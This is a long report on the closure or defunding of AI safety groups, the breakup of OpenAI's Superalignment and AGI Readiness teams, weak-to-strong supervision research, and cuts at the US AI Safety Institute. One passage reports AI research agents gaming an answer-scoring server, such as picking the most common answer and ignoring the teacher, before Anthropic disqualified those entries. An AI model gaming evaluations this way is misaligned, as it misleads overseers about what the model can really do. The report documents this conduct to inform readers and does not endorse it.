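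Readers suggested other motives. One who works in government relations thought press coverage tying AI safety advocates to their wealthy backers might have scared donors off. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident of this and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported CAIP. A third believed, apparently wrongly, that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support and others had followed. As far as other commenters knew, Open Philanthropy had never funded CAIP. Another person in the Apart thread knew of funders who often disagree with Open Philanthropy and had independently decided against CAIP for "actual reasons", but did not say what they were.

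CAIP still reviews important federal bills confidentially and supports a network of volunteers. Its staff also compiled internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor. CAIP says it would need at least $900,000 to restart, enough for six months at $150,000 a month, whereas in May 2025 a donor could have kept the existing team together for another month for $133,000. Other groups lobby Congress on AI, but the former employee knew of none that was developing legislation as ambitious as CAIP's.

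### Arkose and the 78% figure

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers in AI safety. It emailed invitations to 200 to 500 of them each week, and about 2.3% responded. On a call, staff explained the catastrophic risks from AI, suggested safety research close to the person's own field, and pointed out jobs and grants. Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, for an average of 37 minutes each. Only 4% had more than one call.

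In its last appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining reserves would have paid for another year and between 300 and 800 calls. Several funders had told Arkose it was close to their bar. It closed soon afterwards. Over the previous year, it had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones, and had received very little feedback, often none. Arkose guessed that funders worried about the harm a bad call could do, since a senior researcher who came away unimpressed might dismiss the whole subject.

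Its best-known result is that 78% of survey respondents said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of participants answered the survey, so the share among all participants could be anywhere from about 41% (0.52 × 0.78), if everyone who did not answer would have said no, to 89%, if they would all have said yes. People who enjoyed a call are probably more likely to fill in a form about it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

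The survey also had no comparison group. People who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss AI safety are already unusually interested in it, and might have read the same papers or applied for the same jobs a few months later without Arkose's help. Participants answered straight after the call, when they could report only what they intended to do. Arkose could have run a better test by delaying a random half of the calls by six months and then comparing the two groups. With 311 participants, it had enough people to detect a large effect this way.

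Arkose sent participants another form after six months and found that they had taken concrete steps. It published these results only in aggregate to protect privacy, and it had no comparison group.

The value of the calls therefore remains unknown. Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring forward a professor's involvement by one to three months. If the calls did this for even a tenth of the 311 participants, the field gained 31 to 93 months of involvement from senior researchers, though presumably most of them were not working on safety full time. If the calls changed almost nobody's plans, Arkose mainly advised people who would have become involved anyway.

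Arkose's reading list, list of jobs and grants, and database of interested researchers stayed online, but Arkose expected to update them less often. One commenter said they knew of no other organization that did the same work.

### Did the field drop its weakest projects?

Some projects in a growing field should close, because money and staff spent on weak work cannot go to better work. But these closures are evidence of a healthy field only if the groups that closed were worse than the ones that survived.

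Most of the seven closures do not support this claim. The Meridian Institute, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and the two funds closed for reasons other than a funder judging their AI safety work weaker than somebody else's. If Hepburn was right about the LTFF's delay, AI Safety Support had met the usual standard, and only the closures of CAIP and Arkose could support the claim.

The evidence against CAIP is moderately strong, because several funders independently declined to fund it and a sympathetic former employee described serious mistakes. Arkose seems to have been a borderline case. Neither was obviously a bad project, and no funder has published a comparison of either one with the work it supported instead.

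The organizations that survived also count against the claim that closures remove weak projects. AI Safety Camp survived because two people could afford to work without pay, which is evidence of their commitment but not much evidence of the camp's quality. There is some separate evidence that the camp is good. At least six former participants have worked at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and they include both of its co-founders. One alumnus who works there doubted that any other formal programme could have brought him into the field. The organizers collected these success stories themselves, but a field that relied on closures to remove weak projects could easily have lost the camp.

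A shortage of money explains less in 2025 than in 2023. Coefficient Giving alone spent about 2,000 times as much on AI safety that year as Arkose had asked for. The large funders could have afforded Arkose, so they must have doubted its value or lacked the time to look closely. CAIP's case is less clear because many foundations cannot easily fund lobbying and SFF had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) organizations.

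### Why funders rarely explain a refusal

When Arkose closed, a commenter who admired its work accepted that funders had good reasons not to discuss every rejection, but regretted that people could learn so little from the rejections. Funders have rarely explained those reasons publicly, but there are at least three good ones.

Grantmakers have had little time to explain rejections. In its second round, the AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. If a careful explanation takes two hours, writing one for each of about 90 rejected applicants would take 180 hours, more than a month of one person's work. Some applicants would then ask the funder to reconsider. Apart wanted the chance to do this, and believed it had good answers to the doubts that funders usually raised too late for it to respond.

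The reasons are also often about people. A funder may doubt that a director can manage a team, or may have heard in confidence that a lobbyist offended an important office. Publishing such reasons could damage someone's career based on a rumour, and people would stop giving funders honest references. At least some of the refusals to fund CAIP were based on what third parties had said. Even a private explanation can reveal the source when only two or three people could have known the facts.

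Feedback from a dominant funder can also make organizations' work more alike. AI Safety Camp's organizers had heard that another group could get Open Philanthropy's money only by adopting research topics the funder's staff liked. Arkose chose to close partly because it did not want to transform its work to please funders. If the largest funder told every applicant what it wanted, it would soon receive many similar proposals, some from people who had dropped a better idea.

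Even when a funder says nothing about an applicant, other donors notice that it did not give and may count that against the applicant. One commenter on CAIP's appeal said they could not judge a lobbying group from outside, so they took the large funders' refusals as a sign that something was wrong. This is sensible for one donor, but if every donor does it, eight refusals may contain only two or three real assessments, and the applicant cannot correct mistakes in any of them. AI Safety Support lost a possible backer because of a mistaken belief that someone had judged it negatively.

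Individual donors can also make their own assessments, though few have the time for a public review of possible recipients like *Where I am donating in 2024*, which put CAIP on a shortlist of five.

The arguments for silence are strongest when the alternative is publishing detailed criticism. They hardly apply to telling an applicant privately whether the obstacle is the funder's budget or the project's merit. Doing so takes one sentence, reveals nothing confidential and would have been enough to help Hepburn. The LTFF did tell Apart that the fund was short of money, which let Apart explain its situation to the public.

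### The AI Safety Fund loses its administrator

The AI Safety Fund lost its independent management because of a failure that had little to do with AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. It had just over $10 million for outside research on the risks of advanced AI. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", part of the Meridian Institute. The Forum is the four companies' own association, so independent management put some distance between them and the researchers they funded.

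Meridian Institute was a nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997 that worked mostly on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. In May 2025 it announced that it would lay off most of its staff and wind down by the end of September (Meridian Institute, 2025). It blamed already weak finances, a decline in new work, and recent US policy changes that had reduced funding for nonprofits. The chair of its board said "we're out of runway". There is no sign that the AI Safety Fund contributed to the crisis.

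The Frontier Model Forum then took over managing the fund. In December 2025 its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects that had received a total of more than $5 million, including Apollo Research's work on detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Researchers had responded to calls for proposals from late 2024, so some waited about a year for the announcement. The change of management may have caused part of the delay, though the Forum has not said so.

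The AI Safety Fund kept its money but is no longer independent. An unofficial copy of its transition notice lists the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage of the new arrangement. That connection could help researchers choose useful problems, but it also means that an association of AI companies now selects the outsiders who study the dangers of those companies' products. The fund's second round included academics and independent testers, and nothing suggests that the Forum turned down anyone for being too critical. However, the Forum has not published the rejected proposals, so outsiders would find it hard to tell.

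According to the Frontier Model Forum's current *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. The fund's earlier grants produced useful tools for measuring biological risks. In June 2025, the Forum described one of them as a 322-question test of whether an AI system can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory.

### A founder moves on

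The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019, depended heavily on him. It built tools for working with uncertain numbers. In Squiggle, its programming language, a user can enter a cost as "somewhere between $2 million and $5 million" and carry that range through a calculation. QURI also maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that works in a similar way, and wrote more than 90 posts for the Effective Altruism Forum. At different times it employed a full-time researcher and a full-time software engineer, but in its last year Gooen did most of the work himself.

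In 2026 QURI announced that it would stop developing new software and doing new research. Gooen had accepted a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which he expected to do more good. He had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon and felt increasingly limited by how much computing power QURI could afford.

Funding was also a factor, though not because of a recent refusal by any one funder. Gooen said in the comments that raising money had never been easy, even though he usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Most funders close to the field had turned to technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund and later a programme at Coefficient Giving had taken an interest in forecasting tools, but both closed fairly quickly. Better funding might have paid for more computing power and a larger team, but powerful AI would still have seemed just as near.

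QURI handled its wind-down unusually well. It has money to keep Guesstimate, Squiggle's website and an AI tool for reviewing written work online for at least four years, and part-time contractors will install security updates. It is ending only projects that stopped working some time ago. When a reader offered to take QURI over, Gooen replied that it had no staff and little intellectual property, and suggested that a new organization might make more sense. Gooen remains in AI safety, now at a large company, but the field no longer has a group whose main job is to improve these tools.

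### Two funds that closed by choice

The LTFF, which had kept AI Safety Support waiting and refused both Apart and CAIP, closed too, in 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its managers had mostly worked part time, alongside jobs in research or running other organizations.

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained its closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund began, few other funders made grants for AI safety, but several now run large programmes for similar applicants. The fund's managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors choose projects together.

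The third problem Parikh described was that the fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Many of the grants that excited him most were legally awkward for CEA because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to political advocacy. Over time he came to consider only grants that CEA could comfortably handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but he did not want to work under it. Small groups with unusual plans presumably lost out without knowing it, because applicants cannot see which grants a fund has stopped considering.

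The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka was one of the old fund's managers and had founded the platform that would distribute most of its money, so Lightcone waived its 5% fees, worth up to $140,000. One commenter supported the plan but noted that the fees were the smaller conflict of interest. The larger one is that, in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

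EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the same day. It chose a new name because the LTFF's reputation had depended on the judgment of particular people. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads the fund full time. It supports new projects on technical safety and governance, usually with grants of less than $150,000, and accepts applications at any time.

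The two teams disagree about who should make grants. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they are judging and struggle to recognize good ideas that are unfashionable, so the LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time doing such work themselves. EA Funds believes its Animal Welfare Fund did so well mainly because it had a full-time leader, and wants the new fund to have one too. AI Safety Support's experience favours a full-time team, at least for small applicants, who need a prompt answer more than a brilliant judge. EA Funds has made quick replies a priority, but warned that they would be slower in the first few months.

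The new fund's seed grant would pay for only about 21 grants of the LTFF's average size, and equals two months of the additional $450,000 a month that the LTFF needed in 2023. EA Funds is trying to raise much more, arguing that new organizations must exist before the field can make good use of the large donations it expects. It has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, with figures on its grants and explanations of some of them, but has made no similar promise about the applications it refuses.

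Longview Philanthropy closed its Emerging Challenges Fund the same year. The fund was open to donations from the public and supported work on dangers from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) reported $1.5 million from 2,171 people that year, an average of about $690 each. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page explains that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors.

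The two closures left small donors with fewer options. The charity Giving What We Can had relied on these two funds to distribute the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the charity approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for assessment in 2026, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can did not want to spend everything on nuclear risks, so it will hold at least part of the donations made since October 2026 until it has assessed more funds in early 2027.

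## OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI broke up two safety teams in 2024, even though it raised $6.6 billion that year and was hiring rapidly. The better-known team, Superalignment, had existed for just over ten months.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI usually made its AI systems behave well through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's judgments. The company expected this method to fail with superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. A superhuman assistant might write a million lines of code that no expert could check. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a new team with four years to solve the problem.

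The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI would then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more powerful systems. Before anyone could rely on it, the team would have to learn to train it on tasks that people cannot grade, and to search it for harmful behaviour and suspicious internal workings. The team would test those checks on models it had trained to misbehave. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only when the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

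Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and a former FHI researcher. Most of Leike's existing team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Another member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had resigned from the Future Fund with the rest of its staff eight months earlier.

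OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike said on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", but it was unclear how much the team would get. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year at that point and its total doubled annually, the team's 20 units a year would be 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth.

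The timing was just as vague. Kahn's *Fortune* investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), quoted a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In the example above, the team would get 20 units in its first year under the first reading and one or two under the last, which would have let OpenAI give the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking its promise.

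OpenAI later disputed that it had promised the computing power to Superalignment. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked in the summer of 2024 how the company was honouring the commitment and, if it wasn't, what percentage of its computing power it devoted to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years", the broadcaster NDTV reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

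The original announcement partly supports them. Right after introducing the team, OpenAI dedicated the 20% to "this effort". It later dedicated the 20% to solving superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, additional work. If OpenAI counted that work toward the 20%, it was keeping a different promise from the one it had announced. Kwon's answer gave no figure for what any team had received, so the senators could not check whether OpenAI had kept even the broader promise.

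### A weak teacher and a strong student

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superintelligence, so the team studied a small AI model supervising a large one.

The Superalignment team first trained a small model on questions with correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model only on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the ceiling.

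Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

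Burns and colleagues favoured the explanation that a student can do better than the labels it learns from because a large model has already picked up most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text. The labels only have to show it which task to perform. The risk is that the student also learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited training data it would copy the teacher perfectly, and the PGR would be 0.

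The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost none with the smallest teachers. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, worked better than making one large jump in size.

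The results were worst for predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people will prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers could reach 30% to 40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but to find that moment they needed the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

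The paper's most striking improvement came from training the student partly on its own answers. In a simple version described by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that later repeated the experiment, the training target is a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's current answer, with the student's answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose the teacher puts the probability of "yes" at 0.4 and the student puts it at 0.9, which rounds to 1. With equal weights, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, which still favors "yes" even though the teacher leaned toward "no". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, a method of this kind raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

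The method did not work in every setting, and Burns and colleagues called their results a proof of concept. They also said their test may have been too easy, partly because future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, and therefore at copying human mistakes, whereas the models in the experiment had no practice imitating smaller models. The larger students agreed less often with their teachers' errors.

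The large models had also been trained on many human answers to similar questions, while no training text contains examples of superhuman work. To check whether this exposure explained the results, the researchers ran a smaller test with image models whose earlier training used no labels. The students still did much better than their teacher, which is somewhat reassuring, but recognizing images is very different from judging a superhuman system's honesty.

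With the paper came free code and a $10 million grants programme for outside researchers, according to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

### What later work has made of the experiment

The basic effect has held up. EleutherAI trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the output of one with 0.5 billion, parameters being the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The larger model outperformed the smaller one on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The proposed improvements did much less well. Training with the confidence method gave better results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the overall advantage was small enough to be due to chance. This does not refute the 80% result, because Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from the method at these model sizes.

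Mathematical work suggests that a poor teacher limits even a very capable student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived bounds on the student's errors, which imply that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated (right about as often as its confidence suggests), and that training the student too long on the teacher's labels does harm. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simplified model in which the student can surpass its teacher only if its earlier training has put it close enough to a good solution. It then improves for a while and stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. If real systems behave the same way, people's consistent mistakes will be much harder to remove than random ones.

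The highest score so far came from AI agents at Anthropic, the rival company where Leike now works. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

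Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Another method, which had scored 0.78, produced no significant gain when Wen and colleagues tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. They suspected that they had not drawn out the large model's knowledge properly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tended to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets.

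The agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct ones. That made the problem much easier than supervising a superhuman system, where there would be no such server. The agents also tried to cheat. On the mathematics questions, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

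### How the team ended

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. After most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until the following May but, according to Kahn's sources, never went back to work. Superalignment thus lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power.

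The team needed that influence because OpenAI divided its computing power among research groups every quarter. Between these reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests and that it never received close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

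Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Another disputed this, saying the shortage had troubled the team from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence did not cause the problem, though it would have made the problem much harder to fix.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some probably belonged to the team, which like any research group had reason to want more chips. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and OpenAI's later position is consistent with it, because Superalignment could have received very little of the 20% if the company had promised it to safety work in general. The team therefore very likely got much less computing power than it expected. The evidence about motive is weaker. OpenAI's leaders may have lost interest in the work or preferred to give scarce chips to products that earned money.

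Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. In his parting message, Sutskever said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike wrote in his that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*.

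Leike's criticism deserves more weight than Sutskever's praise because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back a former employee's shares if that person criticized it publicly. Staff who refused to sign could also lose their shares. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, which it described as folding them into its wider research organization. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended their approach in a joint statement that called for rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift from theories about how to make later models safe to testing the models OpenAI was building.

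There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across a company. People who work beside the engineers see new models early and can influence how the company trains them, while a separate team may write papers that nobody uses. Holmes took these arguments for the change seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

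Superalignment existed to prepare for systems that nobody had built yet. A researcher on a product team will usually have more urgent tasks, and no longer has a manager whose job is to request computing power for long-term work. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI still employed the team's remaining members, but it immediately gave up the shared programme and the four-year deadline.

### Nearly half the safety staff

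Many of the others soon left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August, a loss of nearly half. He gave the estimate in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), which also appeared in *Fortune*.

The figure is Kokotajlo's own count, made four months after he left the company. It also depends on who counts as a safety researcher, since OpenAI had many other people working on the safety of its current products. But the names in Goldman's article support it. Besides Sutskever and Leike, she listed eight people who had left, including John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders. Three others on the list, Collin Burns (the lead author), Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. With Kokotajlo himself, that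 makes 11 of the 14. Sutskever and Leike had also worked on the paper, so at least five of its 12 authors had left.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," believed in its scientific approach to risk, and welcomed rigorous debate. In these comments, the spokesperson did not dispute the number. By then, OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. His appointment may have improved oversight, but it did not replace the researchers who had left.

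Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated more on products, and did not think they were coordinated. He suspected that many of those leaving shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. His doubts had begun before the board crisis, and the removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sort of sealed the deal".

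Some safety research continued at OpenAI, by his account. He still had friends there working on AGI safety, and he told Goldman that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. His estimate also would not include any replacements OpenAI hired.

### AGI Readiness

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, five months after it disbanded the Superalignment team. The AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with increasingly powerful AI. It did not build or train models. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, led the team as senior adviser.

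Brundage announced his resignation and the end of the team in the same post. He thought his research would have more impact outside the company, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done most of what he set out to do there. He also found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish increasingly restrictive. He wrote that warnings about the urgency of AI risk are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

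Brundage's departure was much friendlier than Leike's. Altman had commented on a draft of Brundage's post, and OpenAI publicly supported his plans. Brundage complained more about AI companies in general than about OpenAI, and nothing he wrote suggests that the company had refused his team resources.

Brundage's job had been shrinking, though. He had once worked on methods for testing AI systems and a wide range of policy questions, but by 2024 he worked only on preparing for AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had recruited senior people with government experience to run other parts of its policy work. Meyer suggested that losing Brundage's economists to one of them may have finally led him to leave. This is a guess, and Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions.

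AGI Readiness's economics sub-team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The company distributed the other members among its teams, and some projects went to a new mission alignment team. OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to the broader question of whether the company was ready for what it was building.

Rosie Campbell's experience shows why an offer of reassignment may not keep staff. She had worked closely with Brundage on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and whether AI systems could be sentient. Members of the team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue this work, and she left soon after him. She gave this account in court in May 2026, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and said that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work.

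Campbell testified for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers presumably chose her because her evidence helped their case. But she had given the same reason in her 2024 farewell message to colleagues. The jury found for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict does not settle whether she was right about the value of the team's work.

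### Where the leavers went

Several of the best-known people who left continued in related work. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024, and Sutskever founded a company that aims to build safe superintelligence. Kirchner, a main author of the weak-to-strong paper, worked with Leike on Anthropic's 2026 follow-up.

Others turned to policy. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) to California's governor and legislative leaders about SB 1047, a state bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the letter argued that the company's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill a month later. Kokotajlo and Saunders could hardly have published such a letter while they were employees. Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit that would work on AI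 policy.

The field therefore lost fewer people than OpenAI did. If Kokotajlo counted himself among the 14 who left, at least five of them went on to related work: Leike, Schulman, Sutskever, Kirchner and Kokotajlo. Sutskever is the hardest to classify, because his company is trying to build superintelligence as well as make it safe. Goldman did not report where most of the others went, but nothing suggests that they all gave up the subject, so the field lost at most nine of the 14 and probably fewer. Brundage and Campbell left after Kokotajlo's count.

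Part of the research programme also moved. Superalignment had planned to build an automated alignment researcher by July 2027. In April 2026, two of its former members helped show at Anthropic that AI agents could do one narrow piece of alignment research better than people. The main experiment cost only $18,000. The result is progress on the original plan, but it is far from the general researcher OpenAI had described, since most alignment problems have no score for an agent to improve.

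Researchers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic remain in the field, but they can no longer examine OpenAI's unreleased models or argue with its managers about a launch date. According to Meyer, such arguments mattered in 2024, when Murati often had to settle disputes between safety researchers and the commercial side, and staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release. Alignment methods that Anthropic publishes can help OpenAI only if someone there wants to use them and has the computing power to do so.

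Brundage recognized this and urged people to keep working at OpenAI, because what employees do and say shapes the company's culture. OpenAI had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work. He had not accepted when he left, because doing so might compromise his independence or make others doubt it. But if he refused, he would know less about the systems he was writing about.

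## Federal layoffs and stalled growth at the US AI Safety Institute, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who leave an AI company usually lose access to its unreleased models, but a federal office can examine them from outside the company. The Biden administration launched it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to test advanced AI systems and develop standards and guidelines for making them safe. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department, and companies worked with it voluntarily. *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (Insurance Journal, 2025) credits its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, with agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

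The institute was small. It received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Press reports from early 2025 did not give its headcount. The best available comparison is from July 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart.

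### Why a new office was easy to cut

On February 19, 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. All its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Federal workers are typically on probation for their first year or two in a post, sometimes including after a promotion, during which agencies can dismiss them more easily than permanent staff. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was targeting probationary workers across the government.

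Cutting probationary employees does the most damage to new organizations. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) gives NIST's workforce as roughly 3,400, so the 497 made up about 15% of it. The institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation, so under the same rule it would have lost more than half of them.

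The institute's staff also had reason to fear that the administration disliked their work. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, although this did not abolish the institute. Staff were not invited to an AI summit in Paris that February, where Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) left open whether the administration was targeting the staff for their work or because they were the easiest people to fire.

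### 497 forecast, 73 dismissed

The forecast came from anonymous sources, and reporters differed in how firmly they stated it. Axios wrote that the institute "is gutted", although the dismissals had not yet happened. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, reported that NIST might fire as many as about 500 people and had told some of them so, but that officials had not settled the final number. It said the institute "could also face cuts".

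Commentators soon treated the plan as settled. Meyer wrote the next day that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for". A day later, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) stated that Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss the 497, although the number came from press reports. Frazier also compared the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who had earned doctorates in AI in 2022. But many of the 497 worked for CHIPS for America, which subsidizes semiconductor factories and research. NIST reportedly planned to dismiss 57% of the CHIPS staff working on manufacturing incentives and 67% of those working on research.

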